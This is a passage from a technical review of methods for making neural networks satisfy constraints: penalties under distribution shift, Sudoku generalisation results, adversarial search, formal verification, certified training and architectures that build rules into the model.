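A shift can also change the equation's parameters. *Learning Physics from an Imperfect Ancestor* (2026) studies neural operators, which are networks that solve a whole family of equations. Their accuracy drops sharply for parameters outside the training range. The paper's method extrapolates the operator's solution to the new parameter and uses the result as a rough first guess for training a separate physics-informed network, with the penalty computed for the new equation. The first guess was needed because a network trained from scratch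 on the Allen–Cahn equation consistently settled on zero everywhere, which satisfies the equation but is not the intended solution.

Studies of problems other than diffusion also report good results outside the training range. The literature summary in *Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) lists promising extrapolation for the advection, compressible Euler, Schrödinger and Poisson equations, often close to the edge of the training data, and accurate predictions of fatigue cracks in gas turbine nozzles. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a review of machine learning in physics, recommends always validating such extrapolation and including an uncertainty estimate.

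### Sudoku puzzles with fewer clues

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that a neural network should work with a symbolic program that enforces strict rules where such rules exist and take little compute to check. Their main evidence comes from Sudoku, where a solver must fill a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit once. Researchers train networks on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits and test them on puzzles with 17 to 34. The rules stay the same, but puzzles with fewer given digits usually require longer chains of deduction.

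The accuracies that Kong and colleagues quote match those in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), which introduces AKOrN, a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. SATNet's result on the harder puzzles had already appeared in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (2024), which introduces the IRED network. The first four rows of the table come from this comparison, and the last two from a separate experiment. All figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

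| System | Learns from | Clues in training | Similar puzzles | Puzzles with 17–34 clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | solved puzzles | 31–42 | 98.3 | 3.2 |
| Recurrent relational network | solved puzzles | 31–42 | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| IRED | solved puzzles | 31–42 | 99.4 | 62.1 |
| AKOrN | solved puzzles | 31–42 | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| SATNet | solved puzzles | 26–77 | 67.8 | 6.8 |
| Convolutional network | stated rules | 26–77 | 93.7 | 27.4 |

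Kong and colleagues contrast these networks with *NeurASP* (2023), which breaks no rules. Its network reads the digits from a picture of the puzzle, and a logic solver fills in the blanks. With only 25 training pictures, the system solved every test puzzle. The paper does not test puzzles with a different number of clues, but the solver works for any number, so the rules should hold as long as the network reads the digits correctly. The paper also reports on a network that fills in the grid by itself and uses the rules only during training. That network solved 66.5% of similar puzzles, so the perfect record depends on applying the rules when the system is in use.

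This is strong evidence for letting a solver handle Sudoku, but it is indirect evidence about constraint losses, because the first four networks never minimised one. *SATNet* (2019) describes a layer that solves a smoothed version of a logic problem and learns the problem's rules from examples. If SATNet learned rules that work only when there are many clues, its collapse shows that it learned the wrong rules, but not what happens when a developer states the right ones.

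The convolutional network in the last row is a closer match. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (2023) writes Sudoku as 8,991 logical clauses and trains the network without solutions, using a loss that is zero exactly when the completed grid satisfies every clause. Stating the rules helped, but this network still kept only 29% of its accuracy on the harder puzzles, compared with 10% for SATNet trained on the same puzzles with their solutions.

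Even here, the network did not satisfy its constraint reliably before the shift. It reached 93.7% by filling in the one digit it was most confident about, running again on the new grid, and repeating. When it filled all the blanks at once, it solved 2.4% of the puzzles. The result therefore shows how a partly learned constraint and a repeated procedure generalise together.

A proper Sudoku has exactly one solution, so every wrong grid breaks a rule or changes a clue. The share of failed puzzles is therefore also the share with at least one violation, but it doesn't measure how many violations there are. One network in *NeurASP* solved only 29.1% of its puzzles even though 89.3% of the digits were correct. If errors were independent, a network with a 94% chance of filling each of 55 blanks correctly would solve only about 3% of puzzles. SATNet's fall to 3.2% could therefore reflect a modest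 rise in wrong digits.

The easy and hard puzzles come from two separate datasets, although Kong and colleagues describe the test as a controlled one that varies only the number of clues. The dataset used for training contains about 10,000 puzzles and the other about 198,000, according to *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025), which uses the same split. The small training set may have contributed to the failures.

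### Whether failure was inevitable

Kong and colleagues' argument does not establish that the loss of accuracy under a shift is "a theoretical inevitability", as they call it. They rely first on a 2021 paper in which Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue that almost every new input in a high-dimensional space lies outside the region spanned by the training data. If that made failure inevitable, the networks would also fail on new puzzles with 31 to 42 clues, but they solve 98% to 100% of those.

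They also cite a 2024 theorem, which they summarise as saying that a network approximating any computable function gives wrong answers on some inputs. That summary is too broad, because a single ReLU unit computes the function max(0, x) exactly. Even where such inputs exist, the theorem gives no reason to expect them to make up 10% of a test set, or even 1%. Sudoku is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently as the grid gets larger, but this does not help their argument either, because all the puzzles in these tests are 9 × 9.

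*Recurrent Relational Networks* (2017) also provides direct evidence that networks can solve hard puzzles. Its network, trained on puzzles with as few as 17 clues, solved 96.6% of the 17-clue test puzzles. Kong and colleagues write that this type of network needed 216,000 training examples and that its accuracy still collapsed on harder puzzles, but they combine two experiments. The network that solved only 28.6% of the hard puzzles was trained on a smaller, easier dataset.

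More computation at the time of use can recover much of the lost accuracy. AKOrN's accuracy on the harder puzzles rose from 17% to 52% when it ran for more steps. It reached 89.5% by solving each puzzle from 4,096 random starting points and keeping the answer with the lowest "energy", a number the network computes along the way. Low-energy answers were usually correct, so the network could partly distinguish good answers from bad ones, but low energy does not prove that an answer is correct. The 89.5% result also does not establish Kong and colleagues' claim that accuracy levels off at 4,096 starting points.

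*Self-Supervised Transformers as Iterative Solution Improvers for Constraint Satisfaction* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ConsFormer, another network that relies on repetition, but one that does train on stated rules. It learns to improve a randomly filled grid by one step. For each digit, its loss adds up the probabilities that the network gives to that digit within a row, column or box, and penalises any total other than 1. In use, the network repeats the step until the rules hold or it reaches a limit. Xu, Li and colleagues report that it generalised to harder puzzles better than any earlier neural method. According to Kong and colleagues, increasing the number of steps from 2,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points but left it well below 100%.

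Kong and colleagues say that a purely neural system with a violation rate below 1% on a shifted test would refute their thesis. So far, the results support it. Their advice to check solutions before using them is sound even if the thesis is wrong, because a computer can check a finished Sudoku in less than a millionth of a second.

### Penalties that held under a shift

*Constrained Machine Learning Through Hyperspherical Representation* (Signorelli and Lombardi, 2025) includes a test designed so that the constraint was likely to fail. The network takes 128 numbers and returns 768, which must form a point no further than 10 from the origin. Each input number lay between −0.8 and 0.8 in training and between −1 and 1 in testing. The test range is only a quarter wider, but the chance that all 128 numbers in a test input lie within the training range is less than one in a trillion. On average,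 about 26 fall outside it.

The network had only 500 training examples, and practically all the test inputs required extrapolation. Adding a penalty whose weight the dual method adjusted during training raised the share of test outputs that satisfied the constraint from 34.1% to 91.2%, with about the same prediction error.

Their second test used real time series from a forecasting competition. The network had to predict 48 hourly values from the previous 48, keeping each prediction between two limits and each change between consecutive predictions no larger than the largest jump in the training data. The penalty raised the share of forecasts that satisfied all 190 constraints from 89.4% to 98.0%, but it also raised the relative error from 0.125 to 0.191. The researchers trained on only a fifth of the data to encourage violations and did not impose a particular shift on the test inputs, so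 this is partly a test of overfitting.

The remaining violation rates, 8.8% and 2.0%, are too high for a safety limit but far below the 94.4% of the soft model for control systems. Penalties on training points also succeeded in the London travel study and on Monteiro and colleagues' shifted data.

### What predicts failure

Distance from the training data alone is a poor predictor of whether a constraint loss will generalise. Fesser and colleagues tested all four equations over the same later period, and two predictions stayed accurate while two failed. Signorelli and Lombardi's test inputs almost all lay outside the training range, yet the constraint mostly held. Within a single task, however, results worsened with distance. The violation of each physical equation grew with time, and the soft model for control systems did worst on the shift that did not overlap with its training rates.

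A better guide is whether the network must produce a new kind of output to keep satisfying the constraint. Slower machines need wider ellipses, the solution of Burgers' equation acquires new frequencies, and puzzles with fewer clues need longer deductions. The recurrent relational network needed about 10 steps of reasoning for puzzles with 33 clues, but still benefited from more than 32 steps on puzzles with 17. The successful cases required less change, since the limit of 10 is the same for every input, a higher cost should always make a trip less attractive, and the diffusing wave only has to keep shrinking.

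An experiment in *NeurASP* suggests that rules which change from one input to the next are harder to learn, even without a shift in the test inputs. A network had to find the shortest path through a small grid with eight random connections missing. When training enforced only the rule that the answer must form a simple path, 96.6% of test answers did. Another rule barred the path from using the missing connections, which differ from one input to the next. When the researchers added it to a set of rules that also required the path to be connected and short, 70.5% of test answers obeyed it, and the share that formed a simple path fell from 100% to 30.1%.

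Good results inside the training distribution do not predict good results outside it. The networks for Burgers' equation had almost no error before time 0.5, and AKOrN and SATNet were nearly equal on familiar puzzles but 86 points apart on harder ones. Poor results inside the training distribution may be more informative, since the soft models for control systems already broke their constraints in training.

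These patterns come from a few studies that used different networks, penalties and constraints. None of them trained the same network on both a fixed rule and a rule that varies with the input, then shifted the test inputs in the same way for both, so the effect of the type of rule can't be separated from the effects of the other differences.

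## Searching a whole region for violations

A test dataset, even one with a shifted distribution, covers only the inputs that somebody has collected or generated. If a constraint is meant to hold throughout a region, developers have to check the region itself. Random sampling estimates how often the network violates the constraint there. Adversarial search looks for a violation, and formal verification determines whether one exists.

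### Three checks on one small network

Suppose the function

f(x) = max(0, x) − 1.5 · max(0, x − 0.99)

must never fall as x rises from 0 to 1. It is a network with two ReLU units. Its slope is 1 up to x = 0.99 and −0.5 after that, so it violates the constraint on the last hundredth of the interval.

A sample of 100 random points has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing a stretch that covers 1% of the region. Sampling can still put an upper limit on the violation rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

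Adversarial search usually relies on projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the region and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the constraint loss fastest. If a step leaves the region, PGD moves the point back to the nearest place inside. Any violation it finds is real and can be confirmed by running the network on that input, but failing to find one does not prove that the region has none. In this example the slope is constant on either side of 0.99, so a search that starts at 0.5 has no gradient to follow and stays where it is.

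Formal verification covers all the inputs at once. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and the network is linear as long as no unit switches. In the example, only the second unit can switch within the interval. The slope is 1 when that unit is off and −0.5 when it is on. Inputs above 0.99 turn it on, so the verifier returns one of them, such as 0.995, as a violation. If the factor were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the slopes would be 1 and 0.2, and checking these two cases would prove the constraint for the whole interval.

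Checking every case separately is difficult because n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. Liu and colleagues represent each unit's state by a variable that must be 0 or 1, and pass the problem to a solver for mixed integer linear programs. Such solvers rule out large groups of patterns at once, but Liu and colleagues consider an exact answer impractical at around 1,000 of these variables. A solver can also stop early and return a lower bound on the smallest slope. A bound of at least zero proves that the constraint holds, but a negative bound is inconclusive.

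### Training on the worst input found

Developers can also run the adversarial search during training and compute the penalty at the inputs it finds. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, do this for any region shaped like a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The box may surround a data point, or it may come from the rule itself. One rule for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, applies whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 or more. Training repeats four steps:

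1. Take a labelled example and construct the box that the rule assigns to it.
2. Search the box with PGD for the input with the largest constraint loss.
3. Add the constraint loss at that input to the prediction loss at the labelled example, with a weight on each.
4. Change the parameters to lower the total, then search again, because the change may have moved the worst input.

The objective is therefore to minimise the average over the labelled examples of

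λ · prediction loss at x + (1 − λ) · (largest constraint loss in the box for x).

The penalty points now follow the network's weak spots instead of staying where the developer put them.

Flinkow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The constraint was that changing each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, must not change any output by more than 0.05. For each test image, they checked one random point within that pixel range and one point found by PGD, which took 20 steps from each of 30 random starts.

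| Measure | No constraint loss | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits classified correctly | 99.30 | 96.96 | 86.27 |
| Constraint holds at random points | 85.64 | 98.08 | 99.15 |
| Constraint holds at points found by PGD | 0.49 | 92.38 | 92.18 |

The network without a constraint loss looks fairly robust when checked at random points, but PGD found a violation for all but 0.49% of the images. To see why the two checks can differ so much, suppose an output depends linearly on the 784 pixels, with weights of equal size. The effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, whereas the worst change shifts every pixel so that the effects add up. The worst change in the output is then √(3 × 784), or about 48, times as large as a typical random one.

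Training with DL2 removed most of the violations but lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Training with fuzzy logic, a family of differentiable logics whose truth values lie between 0 and 1, lowered accuracy by 13 points and gave no better protection against PGD. A network that always gives the same output would satisfy this constraint perfectly, so the last two rows mean little without the first. The figures also slightly overstate performance, because Flinkow and colleagues report whichever of the last ten training passes did best on the test set.

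### What 100% means on 64 test inputs

The second experiment uses a small gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. Its controller takes six measurements of speed, angle and position, and shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a straight descending line. One constraint, a Lipschitz condition, requires that near this line the outputs for two states differ by at most 0.3 times the distance between the states. Without a constraint loss, the controller satisfied the condition at 57.81% of random points and at none of the points found by PGD. With DL2, these figures were 100% and 71.88%, and with fuzzy logic they were 100% and 93.75%.

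Flinkow and colleagues do not give the size of their test set, but it seems to be 64 states, because all the percentages in their drone results are multiples of 1/64. For example, 57.81% is 37 out of 64. That size would also fit the amount of data. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, recorded 216 states from nine simulated flights of this drone, and 64 is about 30% of them.

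If so, "100%" means that none of 64 random points, one for each test state, was a violation. The calculation for clean tests then gives an upper limit of 4.6% on the violation rate among such points, with 95% confidence. PGD found violations in the boxes around 18 of the same 64 states. In the other 46 boxes, it found none after 50 steps from each of 80 starts, but it may have missed some.

The smoother controller was also less accurate. Its typical error rose from 0.00036 to 0.00185. The output varies only between 0.181 and 0.193, so the error grew from 3% to 15% of the range.

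### When the search is too weak

DL2's loss is zero wherever the constraint holds, so an adversarial search that starts at such a point has no gradient to follow, even if there is a violation nearby. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) avoid this with quantitative linear logic (QLL), whose loss can fall below zero. QLL translates the rule a ≤ b into a − b, whereas DL2 uses max(0, a − b). A value of −3 then indicates a wider margin than −0.1, so the search can move towards points where the margin is smaller.

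If two parts of a formula have the losses u and v, QLL combines them as follows:

- "and" becomes (1/p) · log(eᵖᵘ + eᵖᵛ), a smooth version of the larger loss;
- "or" becomes −(1/p) · log(e⁻ᵖᵘ + e⁻ᵖᵛ), a smooth version of the smaller loss.

The larger the number p, the closer these come to the exact maximum and minimum.

Flinkow and colleagues used the same formula to train, attack and verify each network. In one task the network sorted pictures of clothes and shoes into ten classes. The constraint was that no footwear class could score higher than the true class if the picture showed clothing, and no clothing class could if it showed footwear. This had to hold throughout a cube around each picture, in which every pixel could change by up to 0.1. The table gives percentages of test pictures, averaged over five networks for each type of training. The verifier examined a random subset of the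 pictures and had 30 seconds for each.

| Training | Classified correctly | Random points | PGD with the training loss | PGD with the QLL loss | Proved for the whole cube | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint loss | 87.4 | 99.9 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| QLL (p = 1) | 84.4 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 2.0 |

Testing random points does not distinguish the three types of network. For the DL2 networks, a search that follows DL2's own loss also finds almost nothing, while one that follows the QLL loss finds violations for 38% of the pictures. The proofs show that between 31.0% and 67.6% of the cubes contain no violation, depending on the undecided cases. DL2's results in the 2025 experiments may therefore also be too favourable, if the search used to test the networks followed the same loss as the one used to train them.

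The discrepancy was even larger on MNIST, where the correct digit had to keep the highest score when every pixel could change by up to 0.2. Networks trained with Gödel logic, a type of fuzzy logic, satisfied this constraint for 94.7% of images when the search for violations used the Gödel loss, but for only 0.3% when it used the QLL loss. The verifier could not prove the constraint for any image.

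The proofs column gives the percentage of test pictures with a proof, not the percentage of networks. Since the five QLL networks averaged 97.4%, the verifier found no proof for some pictures on at least one of them. Each proof covers only the cube around one test picture, so most of the input space is left unchecked.

QLL did less well on harder constraints. On the MNIST task, the verifier proved the constraint for 46.0% of images with QLL, compared with 10.4% with DL2 and none with the other logics. In another task, the network had to recognise the visible faces of a die, and the constraint required exactly one face from each opposite pair. The verifier proved this constraint for 14.7% of the photographs with QLL and 6.2% without a constraint loss.

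In Flinkow and colleagues' MNIST results, QLL tied with STL, an older logic whose loss can also fall below zero, on a constraint that requires only that the correct digit's score stay above a threshold. The verifier proved this constraint for 93.4% of images with each of these logics and for 24.2% with DL2. The tie is an exception to the paper's claim that QLL gives substantially higher rates than any competing logic on every constraint. Because the constraint contains no "and" or "or", the difference from DL2 probably comes from removing the cut-off at zero rather than from the new way of combining formulas.

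### What a sound loss establishes

A loss is sound if its value determines whether the formula is true. For QLL, Flinkow and colleagues prove that a formula is true exactly when its loss is zero or less. The theorem applies when p is infinite, so that "and" is an exact maximum and "or" an exact minimum. Training used values of p from 1 to 10, for which this equivalence can fail.

Suppose p is 5 and both parts of "A or B" are false by 0.1. The loss is

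−(1/5) · log(2 · e⁻⁰·⁵) ≈ −0.04,

which wrongly indicates that the formula is true. For "A and B" the error goes in the safe direction. If both parts are true by 0.1, the loss is about +0.04, a false alarm. A loss of zero or less therefore does prove a rule made only of comparisons joined by "and", such as the one for clothes and shoes.

Even a sound loss can only show that the constraint holds at a single input. Proving it for a whole cube requires showing that the largest loss in the cube is zero or less, and PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum. Flinkow and colleagues note that they have no bound connecting the measured loss to whether the formula is true, although such a bound would be valuable because verification is slow. In their experiments, training took nearly four days of computing and verification nearly nine, even though the networks had just two small convolutional layers,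 which process images patch by patch.

### Formal checks of the drone controller

Kessler and colleagues applied formal verification to smaller versions of the drone controller, with 11 hidden units. One rule required the controller to pitch the drone down whenever it was at least T metres above the line, and a second required it to pitch up whenever the drone was at least T metres below. They trained with T = 2, then looked for the smallest T at which a verifier could prove each rule for every input within the range of the training data.

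For the rule about being above the line, this was 46 metres without a constraint loss, 30 with DL2 and 27 with Gödel logic. For the rule about being below it, it was 42 metres for every network. Kessler and colleagues conclude that the guaranteed region is too wide to be useful.

Some of these proofs may cover no inputs. In Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 paper, the drone's horizontal position ranges from 0.48 to 41.71 metres and its height from −41.68 to 4.20 metres. The target line is y = −x, so the drone can be at most 45.91 metres above the line and 41.20 metres below it. If Kessler and colleagues used the same ranges, no state satisfies the condition at T = 46 in the first rule or T = 42 in the second, and the rules hold at those thresholds only because they never apply. The proofs at 30 and 27 metres cover some states, but only those very far from the line.

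In the 2025 experiments, a larger controller trained with DL2 satisfied a similar rule with T = 2 in 63 out of 64 adversarial searches. The two results are not directly comparable because the networks and regions differed. A box cannot describe "2 metres above a sloping line", so Flinkow and colleagues set the limit on height from the horizontal position of each test state. Still, a controller can pass nearly every search even when there is no useful proof that it satisfies the rule.

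Kessler and colleagues also checked the controller together with a simplified model of the drone's flight. For a range of starting heights, with the other five measurements fixed, the drone was provably within 2 metres of the line after 20 seconds with a controller trained on worst-case inputs, but not with the ordinary controller. Some of these calculations took more than eight hours, and widening the starting range in more than one measurement made the calculations fail.

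### Repeating training until the proof succeeds

Liu and colleagues train monotonic networks in rounds. After each round, a solver looks for the smallest slope anywhere in the input region. If the solver proves that this slope is at least zero, training ends. Otherwise, they raise the weight on the monotonicity penalty and train the network again.

The guarantee comes entirely from the last check, so gaps between the random penalty points affect only how many rounds the procedure needs and whether it succeeds. Liu and colleagues report higher test accuracy than earlier methods with guaranteed monotonicity, including deep lattice networks.

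They divide a deep network into blocks of two layers and verify each one separately, which keeps the problem small enough for the solver. If no block's output ever falls as its inputs rise, the whole network's output cannot fall either. A monotonic network could still fail this check, because two decreasing blocks in a row produce an increasing function. Training therefore applies the penalty to each block as well.

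Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, use violations as training data. For each training example, a solver searches the full range of the monotonic features, with the others fixed, for the worst violation on either side of the example. Suppose a network scores an applicant who earns $45,000 at 672. Among otherwise identical applicants, the solver finds one who earns $40,000 and scores 690, and another who earns $50,000 and scores 666. The next training step labels all three with their average score, 676. The solver repeats the search for every batch because the violations change as the network changes.

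Across four datasets, this reduced the number of violations found from test examples by 62% on average. It sometimes removed all of them but usually left some. Prediction errors stayed about the same or fell. The largest drop was on Boston house prices, where the average squared error fell from 14.37 to 11.66.

This search can find violations between very different incomes, unlike PGD in a small cube, but it starts only from training examples. Searching the whole region for the worst pair took 48 minutes for one feature of a dataset on cars' fuel consumption. A search from one given input added only a few seconds.

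That was fast enough to run the solver for every prediction. Sivaraman and colleagues replace the network's output with the highest output it gives to any input whose monotonic features are no higher and whose other features are the same. If 690 is the highest score at any income up to 45,000, the applicant in the example receives 690. Raising the income only adds inputs to this comparison, so the adjusted score cannot fall. The adjustment guarantees monotonicity for any ReLU network and barely changed the prediction error, but it takes longer as the network grows.

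### Certified training

PGD can only underestimate the largest violation in a region. Certified training instead minimises an overestimate, so if this reaches zero, the constraint holds throughout the region. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the two approaches as minimising a lower and an upper bound on the same worst-case loss. It notes that networks trained on PGD's lower bound usually resist similar attacks but are hard to verify, which is consistent with the low rates of proof for DL2.

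The simplest upper bound comes from interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. Consider the network

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1, with the constraint f(x) ≤ 0.8. The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. If the first is at most 1 and the second at least 0, their difference is at most 1, which exceeds the limit by 0.2. In fact f never exceeds 0.5, because both units depend on the same x and the first cannot reach 1 while the second is 0. Certified training would penalise this network for a violation that does not exist.

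Such loose bounds can force the network to become simpler than the constraint requires. Even so, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that methods based on interval bounds currently give the best results. Some training methods mix the two kinds of bound, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* cites evidence that a loss performs well only if it can move smoothly between them.

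Dividing the region into smaller pieces makes the bounds tighter. In the example, dividing the interval into quarters lowers the largest upper bound from 1 to 0.75, which is enough to prove the constraint. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses such bounds to train certificates that a randomly disturbed system will probably reach its target without entering an unsafe state. It divides the state space into cells and penalises an upper bound on the violation in each one. A loss of zero proves, without any sample points, that the certificate is valid in the whole space.

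Like the number of points in a covering grid, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An image with 784 pixels has too many axes to divide them all, so certified training for images usually works with a small cube around each training image.

The power-grid networks show that bounds over an entire region are possible for some larger problems. Giraud and colleagues add to the training loss an upper bound on the worst violation over the whole range of demand, for grids with 57 to 793 buses (the points where lines, generators and consumers connect). An earlier method solved integer programs during training, which was too slow for large networks. Linear bounds take much less computation, but they don't work with every network design. If the network predicts only the generator settings, a separate program has to calculate the rest of the grid's state by repeated approximation,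 and the bounds cannot pass through that program. Giraud and colleagues therefore also use a network that predicts the voltage at every bus. Each limit then depends on only a few outputs, so verifying it doesn't involve the rest.

Giraud and colleagues report much smaller worst-case violations and the first complete verification of all the operating limits for networks of this kind. Verification here means proving a bound on the worst violation, and that bound may still allow a small breach. However, the design's predicted voltages may not match the actual demand exactly, and the researchers accept an imbalance of up to 1% across the grid.

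## Constraints built into the model, and what a satisfied formula can miss

Penalties, searches and certified training all start with a network that can break its constraint. A hard constraint is built into the model, so it holds on every input, including unseen ones, however training turns out, and it needs no penalty points. However, each construction works only for certain rules, and many make the model slower or less accurate. A rule that holds on every input can also fail to produce the behaviour its author wanted.

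### Output layers without forbidden outputs

Suppose a neural network controls a motor and must never send it a number below 2. Let r be the network's raw output, which can be any number, and let g be a function that is never negative, such as g(r) = log(1 + eʳ). If the controller sends g(r) + 2, the rule holds for every input and every setting of the parameters.

*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to rules that contain "or". For the rule "x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2", the output layer has two branches, g(r) + 2 and −g(−r) − 2, and the network learns which one to use. For a longer rule, a logic solver first rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives, each a set of linear inequalities on the outputs, and the layer gets one branch for each.

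The method covers any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, joined by "and", "or" and "not". It can't handle a rule with a condition on the input, such as one that applies only to applicants without a credit history. The list of alternatives can also become very long. A rule with 20 parts that must all hold, each with two options, can turn into 2²⁰ alternatives, more than a million.

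Hoernle and colleagues tested the layer on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes that form 20 groups, such as trees. The constraint required the network to give nearly all its probability to one group. The table gives percentages of test images.

| Model | Class correct | Group correct | Constraint satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.0 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| DL2 penalty | 75.3 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
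| Network designed for these groups | 71.2 | 84.7 | 100 |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4 | 85.4 | 100 |

The guarantee lowered class accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and raised group accuracy by 1.4 points, while the penalty hardly changed how often the constraint held. But MultiplexNet chose the wrong group for 14.6% of the images. It gave nearly all its probability to the wrong group on those images, which still satisfies the constraint.

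### Monotonicity by construction

An output layer of this kind handles one output at a time, so it can't compare the scores of two applicants. Monotonicity requires control over the whole function. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, obtain it from a Lipschitz constant. They build a network g whose output changes by at most λ when any one input changes by one unit, and then add a simple linear term:

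f(x) = g(x) + λ · Σᵢ xᵢ,

where the sum runs over the inputs that should never lower the output. With λ = 2, the steepest possible fall in g is 2 per unit, and the added term rises by 2 per unit, so f cannot fall. To keep g within its limit, the program rescales the weights of each layer at every training step. Ordinary ReLU units work badly under such limits, so the network uses units that sort their inputs instead.

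The construction guarantees monotonicity in any chosen set of inputs, at any distance from the training data. The developer has to choose a sensible λ, because the slope of f in a monotonic input lies between 0 and 2λ and the network can't follow a relationship that rises faster. The guarantee also describes what happens when one input rises while the others stay fixed. Kitouni and colleagues warn that the design gives unwanted results if the output must rise with each of two inputs that always move in opposite directions in the data.

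They tested the design on noisy samples of the curve y = log x, leaving a stretch without data either in the middle or at the upper end. The ordinary networks fitted the noise and behaved unpredictably in the empty stretch. Beyond the last data point, the direction of their curves depended largely on the noise in the final one or two points. The monotonic networks' outputs never decreased, even when the last few points sloped downwards.

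The constraint helps more in a gap between two stretches of data than beyond the last point. In the gap, a curve that never falls must stay between its values at the two edges, which narrows the prediction considerably. Beyond the last point, the constraint only prevents the curve from falling or from rising faster than 2λ per unit, so the prediction can still be far off.

The LHCb experiment at CERN adopted the design to choose, in real time, which particle collisions to record. Physicists want to keep particles that travelled unusually far before decaying, since some could be of unknown types. In the simulated training data, most such cases came from background effects, so an unconstrained network learned to reject them. Requiring the network's score to rise with distance and momentum corrected this and lost only a few per cent of the ordinary signal. The constraint had to hold even where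 the training data contradicted it, whereas a penalty would have been traded off against the prediction loss on the very collisions the physicists wanted to keep.

### A constraint solver in the training loop

Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, aim for a more general method. It accepts conditions on the input as well as the output, provided that a constraint solver can handle the formula in reasonable time. One of their rules states that an applicant with a salary below 5,000 dollars and no credit history must not get a loan. Training repeats four steps:

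1. Use interval bounds to find the range of values that can reach the network's last layer.
2. Adjust the last layer's weights along the gradient, trying several step sizes, and keep the largest step for which the rule holds throughout those ranges. The inputs that the rule mentions, here salary and credit history, go straight to the last layer, so the check can refer to them.
3. If no step size works, ask the solver for nearby weights that satisfy the rule and fit as many training examples as possible.
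4. Save the network if it is the best so far on separate validation data, then update the earlier layers by ordinary gradient descent.

The last update can break the rule because it changes the ranges from step 1, so the final model is one the program saved before such an update.

The guarantee covers only inputs within set limits, which by default are the lowest and highest values in the training data. It therefore doesn't cover an applicant who earns more than anyone in the data, unless the limits are widened. The condition must also refer to something the solver can read directly from the input. Goyal and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a vehicle that must stop when an object appears in front of it, but they leave such rules to future research because finding the object in an image is itself a prediction.

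Experiments on several tasks compared DeepSaDe with constraint losses. In the household task, the network predicted a family's expenses, which had to total less than its income. In the music task, it had to classify every Beatles song as rock or pop. For the table's third column, a verifier searched for violations near every training and test record, changing each feature (scaled from 0 to 1) by at most 0.1. The column gives the share of records for which it found one. DeepSaDe had no violations in either check.

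| Task | Penalty: test cases satisfied | Penalty: records with a violation nearby | Predictions, penalty → DeepSaDe | Training time, penalty → DeepSaDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses | 93.5% | 97% | squared error 30.5 → 38.4 | 4 minutes → 28 hours |
| Loans | 100% | 0.2% | accuracy 80.2% → 80.0% | 45 seconds → 7 minutes |
| Music | 99.97% | 42% | accuracy 82.5% → 80.1% | 2 minutes → 1.8 hours |

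The music network broke the rule on about one test song in 3,000, yet a small change to the input could produce a violation for 42% of the songs. DeepSaDe removed these violations, but training took 10 to 500 times longer across the tasks.

The loss of accuracy was small in the loan and music tasks but severe in one where the network had to read four handwritten digits and give answers that added up to more than 10. The constrained network got all four digits right in 6.6% of cases, compared with 23.9% for a network without the constraint. On a task about ranking types of sushi, DeepSaDe gave the right ranking in 11.1% of cases, compared with 4.1% for a network trained with a penalty heavy enough to make every test output a valid ranking.

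### Rules that change with the input

Two methods from 2026 enforce rules that vary from one input to the next. Like LMI-Net, they correct the network's initial output. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) covers if-then rules whose conclusions are linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Its layer determines which rules apply to the input, then searches for the nearest output that satisfies them all.

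Constraints are harder to enforce when the allowed outputs lie in separate regions. Suppose the output y must be at most 3 or at least 7, and the network predicts 4.5. Linear programming, a fast and standard way to find the best point under linear constraints, needs a region without gaps, but filling the gap between 3 and 7 would make 4.5 acceptable.

Pal and Li avoid this by giving each point a height, equal to its distance from the proposal, before they fill the gap. The point y = 3 has height 1.5 and y = 7 has height 2.5. Filling the gap adds the straight line between these two points, and the line's height at y = 4.5 is about 1.9. The lowest point is therefore y = 3, which satisfies the rule.

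If the proposal had been 5, both ends and every point on the line between them would have had height 2, so a solver could have returned a forbidden value. Pal and Li's guarantee therefore requires a solver that always returns a corner of the region, as the common simplex method does.

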